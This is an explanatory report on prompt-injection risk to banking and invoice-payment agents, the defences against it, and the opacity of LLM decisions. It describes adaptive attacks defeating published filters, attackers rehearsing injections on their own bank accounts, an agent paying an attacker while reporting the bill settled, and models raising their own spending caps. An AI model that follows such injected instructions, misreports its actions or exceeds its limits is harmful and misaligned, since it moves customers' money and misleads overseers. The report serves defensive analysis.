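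The choice of measure can change which model looks safer. In FinVault, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a slightly lower success rate per attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But at least one of the eight techniques worked on 26.2% of Haiku's weaknesses and only 20.6% of Sonnet's, because Sonnet's failures were concentrated in fewer places. On this evidence, a bank worried about persistent attackers would prefer Sonnet, despite its higher rate per attack.

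Success rates also vary between attackers. In Uchibeke's restricted payment tests, half of the successful attacks came from 2 of 790 contest sessions. Most people failed, and a few found an attack that worked and used it repeatedly, so the 0.18% average success rate is too high for most attackers and too low for those few.

If the attacker learns why a try failed and improves the next one, p rises from try to try, and a formula based on the first try's rate gives an answer that is too low. How much an attacker can learn depends on what they can see. Someone chatting with a bank's assistant sees every reply, but someone who emails a poisoned invoice usually sees nothing unless the money arrives. The attacker in Breckenridge and colleagues' inbox experiment had the same limitation.

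An attacker who cannot see a victim's replies can still practice on their own account. Anyone who can open an account at a bank whose app includes an assistant, such as bunq, can send themselves small transfers and read the assistant's replies until an injection works. The bank's records would then show the first transfer to a real victim as a first try, though the attacker may already have made several hundred. A firm that used the single-try success rate here would badly underestimate its risk, and would do better to ask the vendor for the rate after many tries by an attacker who adapts.

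Evidence conflicts on whether an attack that succeeds against one model will also work on others. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes a 2025 competition in which participants made 1.8 million injection attempts on 22 agents. More than 60,000 succeeded, and some of these led to illicit financial actions. When the organizers tried a selection of the best attacks on 19 models, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 queries, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Uchibeke found much less transfer between models. Of 2,809 attacks on the restricted payment agents, 73 worked on at least one model and only one worked on as many as five.

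The difference probably arises because the competition's organizers selected powerful attacks, whereas Uchibeke replayed everything contestants had sent, including many poor attempts. A skilled criminal would also select powerful attacks. If attacks do transfer, failures at different banks are not independent, and the same attack text could affect many customers of one vendor on the same day.

### From a success rate to a loss

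None of these tests includes the whole chain of controls around a real payment. Zhang's agents could not make payments. The simulated bank in Uchibeke's test rejected invalid amounts and payments that exceeded the balance, and the runs behind the 0.18% figure had no other controls outside the model. FinVault has permission checks and logs, but its designers built them for the simulation. Zeng and colleagues note that financial firms' data and systems are proprietary, which makes it hard for outside researchers to reproduce real conditions.

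A real bank would have several controls that could stop a payment on the contractor's altered invoice. The assistant might have permission to pay only the account already on file. The bank might compare the payee's name with the account number, hold a first payment to a new account or refuse one above a daily limit, and its fraud software might flag the destination. An attack that counts as a success in a test could therefore fail to move any money. But most of these controls apply only to payments, so they would not prevent the leak of a home address or a false message like the one bunq's assistant showed to a customer.

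The tests also don't account for the effort, risk and expense of a real attack. Contestants in a prize competition don't need to hide, and they can spend an evening on one attempt. A criminal has to find victims, hold an account that can receive the money without being traced, and accept that a failed attempt may alert the bank. However, Breckenridge and colleagues point out that a broad email campaign against wallet users would cost very little and would probably succeed against at least some of them.

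A low success rate may not deter criminals, as a rough calculation shows. If Uchibeke's rate of 0.18% applied to emailed invoices, which the study did not test, a criminal would succeed about once in every 550 attempts. If each invoice were for $18,400, like the cleaning contractor's, an attempt would be worth about $33 on average before accounting for the bank's other controls. Sending an email costs a tiny fraction of that. If the other controls stopped 99 of every 100 fraudulent payments, an attempt would still be worth about 33 cents.

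The number of attempted attacks is the largest unknown. An attack success rate measures how often attacks work once the malicious text has reached the model, and no test can establish how many such texts a particular bank's assistant reads in a month. The bank could estimate that number from its incoming documents, but only if it keeps them and looks for failed attacks as well as those that caused a loss.

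## Which defences limit prompt injection, and how well do they hold?

A firm can try to stop its invoice assistant from following instructions in a supplier's PDF, or it can assume that the assistant will sometimes follow them and limit the damage. Defences meant to make the model resist such instructions are easy to add, but many did well in their developers' tests and badly in later ones. Limits outside the model have held up better, but they often reduce the number of tasks the assistant completes, and they don't detect false invoices.

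### Making the model resist

A filter removes or blocks incoming text that looks like an injected instruction. Marking leaves the text in place but puts special characters around it, and the system prompt tells the LLM not to follow any instructions between them. Developers can also train the LLM to rank instructions by source, so that the firm's system prompt outranks a line in a retrieved document. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes all three as current practice.

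Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. Some of the defences target jailbreaks and others prompt injection, and most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them:

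- Spotlighting, a marking method, let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks and more than 95% of adaptive ones.
- MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time. The fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while each scenario in the set was broken by at least one participant.

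These attackers had far more help than a criminal who emails an invoice would have. They had large computing budgets, and their automated attacks on filters could use the filter's confidence score. The study therefore shows that these defences can fail, but not how often they would fail at a bank. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that had six rounds to improve and learned only how many of its attempts had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, the defence PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded, including 56.3% of those on banking tasks. In one banking run, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, but it paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled.

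Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left more to be filled in from a document. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request specified the action and every detail. The rate was 31.1% when the agent had to take details such as the payee from a document, as it would if a clerk asked it to pay the day's invoices. It was 54.2% when the document determined the action itself, although that figure is based on only 24 cases.

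Newer models resist prompt injection much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test in which 16 cooperating AI agents had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon held out for the first 150 tries in 87% of scenarios and for all 320 in 66%. The older Gemini 3.6 Flash and three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each held out in only 1%.

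The attackers in this test only had to cause a tool call unrelated to the user's task, and the call was often harmless. A model might be more likely to resist a request to redirect money. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off Google's defences outside the model. But their results depended heavily on which model ran the attacks. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted for 150 tries in every scenario. That share fell to 87% only when Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker. A bank's test of its assistant can therefore go out of date as criminals get better models, even if the assistant stays the same. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, advise against relying on the model's resistance alone.

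### Limiting what a fooled model can do

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system around it should make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action.

One defence is least privilege, which means giving a tool only the access its job requires. The Frontier Model Forum warns about agents that can read private data, read untrusted content and communicate with outsiders, because an attacker can combine these abilities to steal data. The invoice assistant needs the first two, but the firm could restrict the third by letting it email only addresses already on the supplier list. This would make a data leak much harder, but it wouldn't stop a misdirected payment.

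Software can also check each tool call against a list of permitted actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such system, Progent, cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% in its developers' test. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test on a small open-weight model, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time, but they tried only one handwritten template. How much Progent reduces task completion varies greatly with the work. On a set of more open-ended tasks, Ma and colleagues found that it cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%.

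Payment limits are a simpler defence. The invoice assistant's $25,000 limit is a sentence in its system prompt, and a model that follows instructions in a supplier's PDF may ignore it. If the firm puts the same limit in its payment software, the limit applies whatever the model produces. The agent must also have no way to change the limit, since nine of the ten models that Breckenridge and colleagues tested raised their own spending cap. A limit reduces the size of a loss but doesn't prevent one. The contractor's $18,400 could still go to a criminal, and even a further limit of $100,000 a day would allow losses of up to that amount each day.

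The firm can also restrict what the model may output. If the part that reads invoices can return only an amount, a date and an account number, it cannot pass a false message to the clerk. A format check will still accept a criminal's account number, though, because it has the same format as the contractor's. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar restriction that stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not already in a public index. This blocks addresses an attacker has built to carry stolen data.

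### CaMeL and the cleaning invoice

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, deals with the changed account number by tracking where each piece of data came from. It extends a 2023 proposal by the software developer Simon Willison to use one LLM for planning and another for reading untrusted text. The account in Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, uses an email as its example. For the cleaning invoice, the steps would be:

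1. The clerk asks the assistant to pay the contractor's latest invoice. The planner receives this request and the firm's own instructions, but never the invoice. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the details and creates the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the PDF and labels the contents as coming from outside the firm.
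3. The reader receives the text of the PDF and a narrow question, such as what the account number is. It has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. Instructions hidden in the PDF may fool it, but the most they can achieve is a wrong answer.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with the PDF's label, and anything the program derives from that answer gets the same label. Labels also record who may read the data.
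5. Before the payment tool runs, the interpreter applies the firm's rule that the receiving account must come from a trusted source. This number came from the PDF, so the interpreter refuses the payment or refers it to the clerk.

The rule blocks any account number that comes from the PDF, even a correct one. A workable program would therefore take the account number from the supplier list and use the PDF only for the amount and invoice number. A changed account number in the PDF would then not affect where the money went.

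The payment amount also needs a rule. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example policy that forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount came from untrusted text. That policy would block payment of nearly every invoice, because the supplier writes the amount on it. The firm might instead accept an amount that matches the purchase order. Someone has to write and update such rules for every tool, which CaMeL's designers acknowledge is a burden.

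The rules depend on separating the planner from the reader. An ordinary agent puts the invoice in the same context as everything else, so all its later output might reflect the invoice and would have to be labelled untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of these designs, notes that this output could then never satisfy a rule requiring trusted data.

With CaMeL, an auditor can also read the payment rule and the interpreter's code to confirm that money cannot go to an account number taken from a PDF, as long as the labels are right. Nikolaou and colleagues extend this approach with software that checks the planner's whole program before it runs and can reject it if a required approval is missing.

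### What the separation costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that, in its designers' own test, CaMeL stopped every attack of the kind it was built to stop. It completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and processed about 2.8 times as much text.

Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but show a much larger drop in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues also tested it on the 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo. The table gives their results for adaptive attacks on two of their five models, along with completion rates without an attack.

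| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: attacks that succeeded | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | DeepSeek-v4-Flash: attacks that succeeded | DeepSeek-v4-Flash: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 13% | 94% |
| Spotlighting (marking) | 57% | 50% | 10% | 44% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 56% | 56% | 9% | 100% |
| Progent (permission rules) | 10% | 50% | 7% | 81% |
| ROPE (origin rules) | 0% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
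| CaMeL (separation and origin rules) | 0% | 44% | 0% | 38% |

The choice of model probably explains part of the difference from the designers' results. CaMeL's designers used o3, a strong reasoning model from OpenAI, while Ma and colleagues mostly used small, cheap models. CaMeL's planner has to write a complete program before any of the data is read, which is hard for a weak model. A firm using a frontier model from late 2026 might lose fewer tasks to the defence, but it would need to test this on its own invoices.

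ROPE blocks a payment when the recipient's details come from untrusted content rather than the user. It was as secure as CaMeL on the banking tasks and completed more of them, which suggests that much of CaMeL's loss in task completion comes from planning without seeing the data. But the comparison covered only 16 tasks, and several researchers worked on both AutoDojo and ROPE.

Separation is harder still for an agent that operates software through its screen, because the planner has to prepare for every window or pop-up that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents and kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. A newer design in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) completed 36 of 86 matched tasks, while the adapted CaMeL completed 22.

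### What CaMeL does not protect

Foerster and colleagues distinguish between controlling an agent's actions and ensuring that the data behind them is true. Separation controls the actions. CaMeL's labels also give the data some protection by recording where it came from, but they cannot show that it is true. If the real contractor bills for a cleaning that never happened, the payment goes through because the account number is on the supplier list and the amount matches the purchase order. The firm still needs someone to confirm that the work was done.

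The supplier list also becomes a target. If another tool can update suppliers' bank details from incoming emails, a criminal can change the trusted record instead of the invoice. The firm has to control changes to the list at least as carefully as it controls payments.

CaMeL also treats everything the user types as trusted. If a clerk pastes a paragraph from a supplier's email into a request, that text reaches the planner with the clerk's authority. Tallam and Miller (2025) say in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a company's proposal for extending the design, that CaMeL doesn't inspect the text it shows the user. A summary of a malicious document could therefore repeat a false message, much as bunq's assistant did. Tallam and Miller suggest scanning replies before users see them, but the scanner would be another filter, with the weaknesses of other filters.

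### How much human approval adds

Many of these designs send doubtful cases to a person, so their security depends partly on how well that person checks. Suppose the firm's clerk has to approve 300 payments a day. Opening each PDF and comparing it with the supplier list takes two minutes per payment, which adds up to ten hours. At 20 seconds per payment, the clerk finishes in 100 minutes but has time to read little more than the assistant's summary.

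The rarity of fraud makes this worse. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, the clerk will see about one every seven weeks. CaMeL's designers warn of user fatigue, in which people who are constantly asked for approval start saying yes to everything. Willison adds that even experts lapse, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. The Frontier Model Forum says that some approval steps may create an "illusion of oversight", and that reviewing every output becomes impractical when several agents work in parallel.

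These concerns are reasonable, but neither Willison nor the Forum measured how often approvers catch an injected payment. A firm could find out by adding harmless test cases with changed account numbers to the clerk's queue and counting how many the clerk approves.

If people had fewer requests to approve, they could spend more time on each one. Tallam and Miller propose that an agent should read data freely, ask for quick confirmation of minor changes and need strict approval for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. Mao and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for payments, in which the agent handles pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits and people approve the exceptions. Under such a scheme, the agent would make the usual payment to the cleaning contractor's usual account, but would ask the clerk to approve it if the account had changed. If that left ten cases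 a day, the clerk could check them all properly in 20 minutes.

The content of the approval screen is just as important. In the AutoDojo run where the agent paid the attacker, the agent's report gave the user no sign of a problem. Ordinary software should therefore build the screen from the payment instruction and the supplier record, not from the model's summary. With CaMeL's labels, the software could also warn that an account number came from a PDF and differs from the one on file. The clerk could then phone the contractor on a number the firm already had. The approval must also be out of the agent's reach, unlike the emailed codes in Breckenridge and colleagues' test.

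### Should an agent have authority to pay?

One view is that firms can manage prompt injection like other fraud. Banks issue cards knowing that criminals will steal some of the numbers, and they respond with limits, monitoring and refunds. Clerks pay false invoices too, so it would be unfair to expect software to be perfect. This view fits the advice of the Frontier Model Forum, which recommends that firms use several layers of defence and weigh security against usefulness.

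The opposing view is that an agent should not be able to make payments while prompt injection remains unsolved. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is not good enough in security, because attackers will look for the 1% that work. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes reliable safety guarantees as unlikely for general-purpose agents built on current models, and recommends agents with narrower tasks.

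Prompt injection losses are harder to estimate than card fraud losses, which weakens the comparison. Banks can price card fraud because they have decades of loss records, and stolen cards usually cause many small, separate losses. They have no comparable record for prompt injection. Its success rate can also jump when attackers get a better model, and several banks may suffer losses at the same time. A bank that gave an agent broad authority to make payments would be accepting a risk it couldn't yet estimate.

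A firm doesn't need a good estimate of the attack success rate if it has already capped the loss by other means. A criminal outside the firm has little to gain from fooling an assistant that can pay only accounts on a protected supplier list, only for amounts that match a purchase order and only up to a daily limit. The evidence supports giving an agent that much authority, but not letting it choose new payees, change bank details or raise its own limits. Those decisions should stay with people who can check them against something the agent did not write.

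## Why is an LLM opaque, and how far can its outputs be explained?

Limits on an agent's authority reduce the harm a bad output can cause, but an auditor still has to ask why the model produced it. The auditor may not get a good answer because the calculation is too complex to read, the vendor keeps the details secret, or the model's behaviour varies from one run or one month to the next. Fixing one of these problems often does not help with the other two.

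### A scorecard and an LLM compared

Lenders have long used credit scorecards, which an auditor can read directly. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 500 points and approves anyone who reaches 560. One applicant gains 45 points for income and 20 for five years in the same job, then loses 30 for high debt. The total is 535, so the lender refuses the loan. Anyone with the card can repeat the sum, get the same total every time, and see that the debt made the difference, because the applicant would have scored 565 without that deduction.

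Now suppose the lender gives an LLM the application form, three months of bank statements and a letter from the applicant, and asks whether to approve the loan. The LLM returns a recommendation, perhaps with stated reasons, but the recommendation is not based on a list of points.

The LLM's calculation is complex because it turns each token into a list of numbers and transforms that list through many layers, using billions of stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in tiny steps until the model predicts text well, so developers don't choose them one by one. No single weight sets the penalty for a missed payment, and the effect of a missed payment depends on everything else in the context. Anthropic publishes its research on how LLMs work on a site called the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which calls it surprising that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Anthropic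 has all the weights of its own models, so secrecy can't explain this.

Secrecy is an extra problem for the bank. *Managing AI models' opacity and risk management challenges* (Manoles, 2026) points out that most financial firms build on models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep the training data, design and weights secret. The bank can test the model only by sending it text and reading the replies. Secrecy can affect simple models too. A lender that buys credit scores from a vendor may never see the points that make up each score.

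An LLM's output also varies. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "approve" has a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" has 0.4, the same application will get different answers on different runs. A firm can set the software to always pick the most probable token, which removes most of the variation, but rounding differences between runs can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. Manoles warns that the vendor may also update the model without notice, which may change how it behaves.

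| Remedy | What it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Running an open-weight model on the firm's own computers | Secrecy about the weights, unannounced updates | Complexity, and often secrecy about training data |
| Contract terms on documentation and notice of changes | Some secrecy, unannounced updates | Complexity, random variation |
| Fixing the model version and repeating a set of tests | Updates | Complexity, secrecy |
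| Running the same input many times | Random variation | The reasons for any of the outputs |
| Dividing the output among the inputs | Some complexity | The calculation inside the model |
| Studying the model's internals | Some complexity | Secrecy, which can prevent the study altogether |

### Dividing a score among the inputs

Shapley values are the standard way to divide a model's score among its inputs. Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s as a method in game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members. For a lending model, the inputs are the members and the change in the score is the winnings.

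Suppose a model gives an applicant a 0.30 probability of approval when it receives neither the applicant's income nor their debt. With income only, the probability is 0.50. With debt only, it is 0.40, and with both it is 0.80. The two facts together raise the probability by 0.50. The contribution of each depends on which comes first, so the method tries both orders and takes the average:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
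|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The values always sum to the rise being explained, here 0.50, which is one reason the method is popular. But dividing the rise involves a convention. Income alone adds 0.20 and debt alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when the model has both facts (for instance, a debt may look manageable once the income is known), and the method gives half of it to each.

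A Shapley value also describes the model rather than the applicant. A value of 0.30 for income doesn't mean that a pay rise would improve the applicant's chances by that much, or that the lender was right to rely on income.

### Why free text suits the method badly

For a lending model with ten inputs, an analyst can divide the score among those inputs, but a letter has no such obvious units. The analyst could split it into words, sentences or paragraphs, and each choice would give a different explanation. If the letter states that the applicant has not missed a payment, removing "not" reverses the meaning. A large Shapley value for "not" would be correct, but a loan officer would learn very little from it.

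The analyst must also decide how to leave an input out. With a numerical model, analysts often substitute values from other applicants. With a letter, the analyst could delete a sentence, replace it with a neutral one or blank it out. Deleting it may leave a text that makes no sense, and the model's response to such a text is poor evidence of how it responded to the original.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of inputs, and n inputs have 2^n combinations. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. A 300-word letter, with each word treated as an input, has about 2 × 10^90, so analysts have to estimate the values from a sample of combinations. SHAP, the best-known software for this, provides such estimates. LIME, another common tool, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one case. Manoles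 describes the results of such techniques as approximations, not perfect transparency.

Random variation makes the estimates unstable. If the LLM answers only "approve" or "refuse", the analyst must run the same text repeatedly to estimate each probability. If the analyst ran each of the four combinations in the income and debt example 100 times, chance alone would make debt look at least as important as income in about one analysis in twelve. For a letter with ten paragraphs, explaining one decision would take 20,480 calls to the model, even with only 20 runs of each combination.

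A plausible explanation may also be worthless. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several methods of explaining AI, including those that attribute an output to particular inputs, can produce convincing explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. An auditor could ask, for example, whether the vendor's explanation tool gives equally persuasive results for a copy of the model with scrambled weights.

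An investigator often only needs to know whether a specific part of the input caused an error, which is easier to answer. If the invoice assistant sent a payment to the wrong account and one line of the PDF looks suspicious, the firm can run the invoice 50 times with that line and 50 times without it, in a copy of the system that cannot move money. If the wrong account appears in 45 of the runs with the line and none of the runs without it, the line almost certainly caused the error. The test requires the original context and the same model version, but not access to the weights. It can miss the line's effect if another line in the PDF has the same effect, because removing only one of them changes nothing. The investigator would then have to remove both.

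### What researchers can now read inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's outputs from the calculations inside it. Much of their work concerns neurons, small units that each calculate a single number, called an activation. The activation determines how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the model's running calculation. A large model can have more than a million neurons. If each one represented something recognizable, such as late payments, researchers could follow the calculation by looking at which neurons were active.

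Anthropic (2023) reported that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, such as one in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. This makes it hard to explain a network by examining its neurons one at a time. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are additional models trained to re-express a network's activity as a longer list of features that are easier to interpret. However, a sparse autoencoder only approximates the network, so an explanation based on it may be wrong about the network itself.

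Several studies in 2026 reached much more optimistic conclusions about neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons can describe a model's calculations as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. For one grammar task, about 100 neurons were enough. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons on its most generous measure. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts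 as one job.

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. The researchers studied another Qwen model and switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were examining. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. A bank would need to make harder distinctions, such as between a letter about a missed loan payment and one about a missed delivery.

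In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, but these generally represent related concepts, so a researcher may be able to see how a model recalls a fact even though no single neuron stores it.

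A reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), challenges the idea that this makes models easy to read. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Within the same family, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

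These findings are compatible because each neuron may have a clear function while the model uses far too many for a person to follow. At 286,000 neurons per token, a 500-token explanation of a loan decision would involve 143 million activations. A narrow question may need far fewer, as the grammar task suggests, and software can do much of the searching. But nobody has shown that whether to give an applicant a loan is a narrow question in this sense.

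### What an auditor could do with these findings

The most practical use today is to look for a specific problem in an open-weight model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this on models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours through finetuning, further training for a particular purpose. Comparing each neuron before and after finetuning helped an auditor find those behaviours.

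Suppose an insurer finetunes an open model to sort claims. Its validation team could make the same comparison and might find that neurons related to nationality had taken on a new role. The team could then switch those neurons off and check whether the sorting changed, since a neuron can be active without affecting the decision.

Shone and Dunlap also tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove knowledge from a model. Most appeared to hide hazardous cybersecurity knowledge instead of removing it. The tests did not cover customer data, but the result gives a bank good reason to question a vendor's claim to have deleted such data from a trained model.

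An auditor can't do any of this if the bank uses the model only through a vendor's service, because the bank has no weights to examine. Another LessWrong writer, testingthewaters (2026), notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's techniques work on the leading labs' private designs, but expects at least some of the work to carry over. The main results also come from general text, factual recall and planted behaviours, not from loan files or invoices, so an auditor would first have to show that the methods work on the bank's own tasks.

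Vendors can study their own models, and Anthropic has been doing more of this after incidents. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how models work but now gives more attention to monitoring them and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. This is partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A bank that suffered a serious failure might learn a lot from such an investigation, but it would depend on the vendor to carry one out and could not easily check the result.

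### How well firms understand their models

In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% of firms that used AI or planned to use it said they only partially understood their AI technologies, while 34% said they understood them completely. According to DIGIT, the Bank attributed the partial understanding to the greater use of third-party models. Most of the systems in the survey were not foundation models, and some of the 34% may have meant only that they understood what a tool was for. A claim to understand an LLM completely would be hard to believe, since even its developers don't.

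Few respondents to the 2026 survey claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems, and 凤凰网 reports that 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances of safety. Firms rated their own understanding in both surveys, so the results probably overstate it.

*Managing explanations* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute (Occasional Paper No 24), considers what supervisors should do about models that firms can't fully explain. It finds that existing explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. It also finds that many existing guidelines on model risk management don't mention explainability, though it is implicit in their requirements for documentation, validation, monitoring and independent review. Firms would find those requirements hard to meet with a complex model, and harder still with a third-party model.

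The FSI paper suggests that supervisors may need to accept less explainability from such models in return for better performance, as long as firms assess the risks and have adequate safeguards. It proposes tighter limits where a model helps determine regulatory capital, the cushion that a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or set a floor below which a model could not reduce the required capital.

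A floor is useful because, like a payment limit outside an agent's control, it works even if nobody understands the model. The broader trade-off is easiest to defend where a firm can measure performance. A bank can count how many known frauds a detection model caught, but it has no equally simple measure for a model that summarizes customers' letters. Good average performance also does little to help a customer whom the model wrongly refused.

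### Judging an LLM by its decisions

Michael Hsu, who ran the US agency that supervises national banks from May 2021 to February 2025, thinks supervisors should stop asking banks to explain how an LLM works internally. In *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, he says that when a conventional model fails, a bank can take it apart like a mechanical watch, find the broken piece and fix it. He argues that the real purpose of interpretability was to make such repairs possible, and that a bank can often repair an LLM system without understanding the model, as long as it can see enough of the process to find where things went wrong.

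One of Hsu's main proposals is to divide a task into a fixed series of smaller requests to the LLM. In a money-laundering investigation, one request would produce a summary of a transaction, another would check the transaction against a list of warning signs, and later ones would identify missing customer information, draft a report and recommend whether to file it. Compliance staff would write the requests in advance and could check the output of each. If the final report was wrong, they could look for the first faulty step and rewrite that request. For systems with several agents, Hsu recommends recording the agents' decisions and exchanges so that staff can trace an error to its source. Hsu also sees promise in a model's stated reasoning, but acknowledges that it may not reflect the actual calculation.

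This would work well for the invoice assistant. If one step extracts the account number, another compares it with the supplier list and a third prepares the payment, a clerk can see which step introduced a wrong number. Hsu's method avoids much of the complexity problem but doesn't solve the others. For example, a vendor's update could still make a request that worked yesterday fail today. Hsu also concedes that a series of requests is vulnerable to prompt injection and can become brittle at scale, and that traces of agents' activity may be incomplete.

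The consultancy Deloitte takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that without interpretability, companies can't tell whether a failure came from biased training data, poor design or some other cause, or confirm that a fix works outside the test environment. Deloitte is right that a rewritten request may fix the cases the bank tried and fail on others. But fixes to much ordinary software have the same problem, and firms deal with it by testing widely and watching for new failures. Hsu's approach has a more serious weakness when nobody notices the failure. If a model treats one group of applicants slightly worse than another, every individual decision may look reasonable, and the bank would find the pattern only by comparing results across many applicants.

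Some laws also require reasons for decisions. Manoles points out that a loan officer may have to give specific reasons for a refusal. A lender whose LLM made the right decision 99% of the time would still have to explain each refusal. In one step of Hsu's money-laundering example, the LLM has to give a risk score and the five factors behind it, with percentage weights. The LLM generates these weights as text, so although they look like points on a scorecard, nothing guarantees that they match the calculation that produced the score.

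A lender can meet the legal objection by not letting the LLM make the decision. Manoles describes firms that combine complex models with simpler, interpretable ones. In the loan example, the LLM could extract the applicant's income, debt and years of employment from the documents, and the scorecard could then calculate the 535 points. The lender could give high debt as the reason for refusal. The LLM might still misread a figure or follow instructions hidden in a document, but an auditor could check for such errors by comparing each extracted figure with the bank statement it came from. However, the lender would lose any information that the scorecard doesn't cover, such as a letter explaining that the applicant paid off most of the debt last week.

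## Can an auditor rely on the reasons a model gives?

An LLM that drafts a credit memo or closes a money-laundering alert can also write a fluent paragraph explaining why. That paragraph is another output and, like the percentage weights in Hsu's money-laundering example, may not match the calculation behind the decision.

A log entry is a different kind of evidence, because ordinary program code writes it when an event occurs. If the note on a closed alert mentions a review of the customer's past transfers, the log can show whether the tool ever fetched them.

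Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what caused the output. An explanation can be accurate about the customer and still be unfaithful. For example, if a model closed an alert because a comment in the file described the customer as low-risk, its note might correctly cite the customer's steady salary but omit the comment.

### Explanations written after the decision

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this reasoning can affect the answer, because it is in the context when the model produces the answer.

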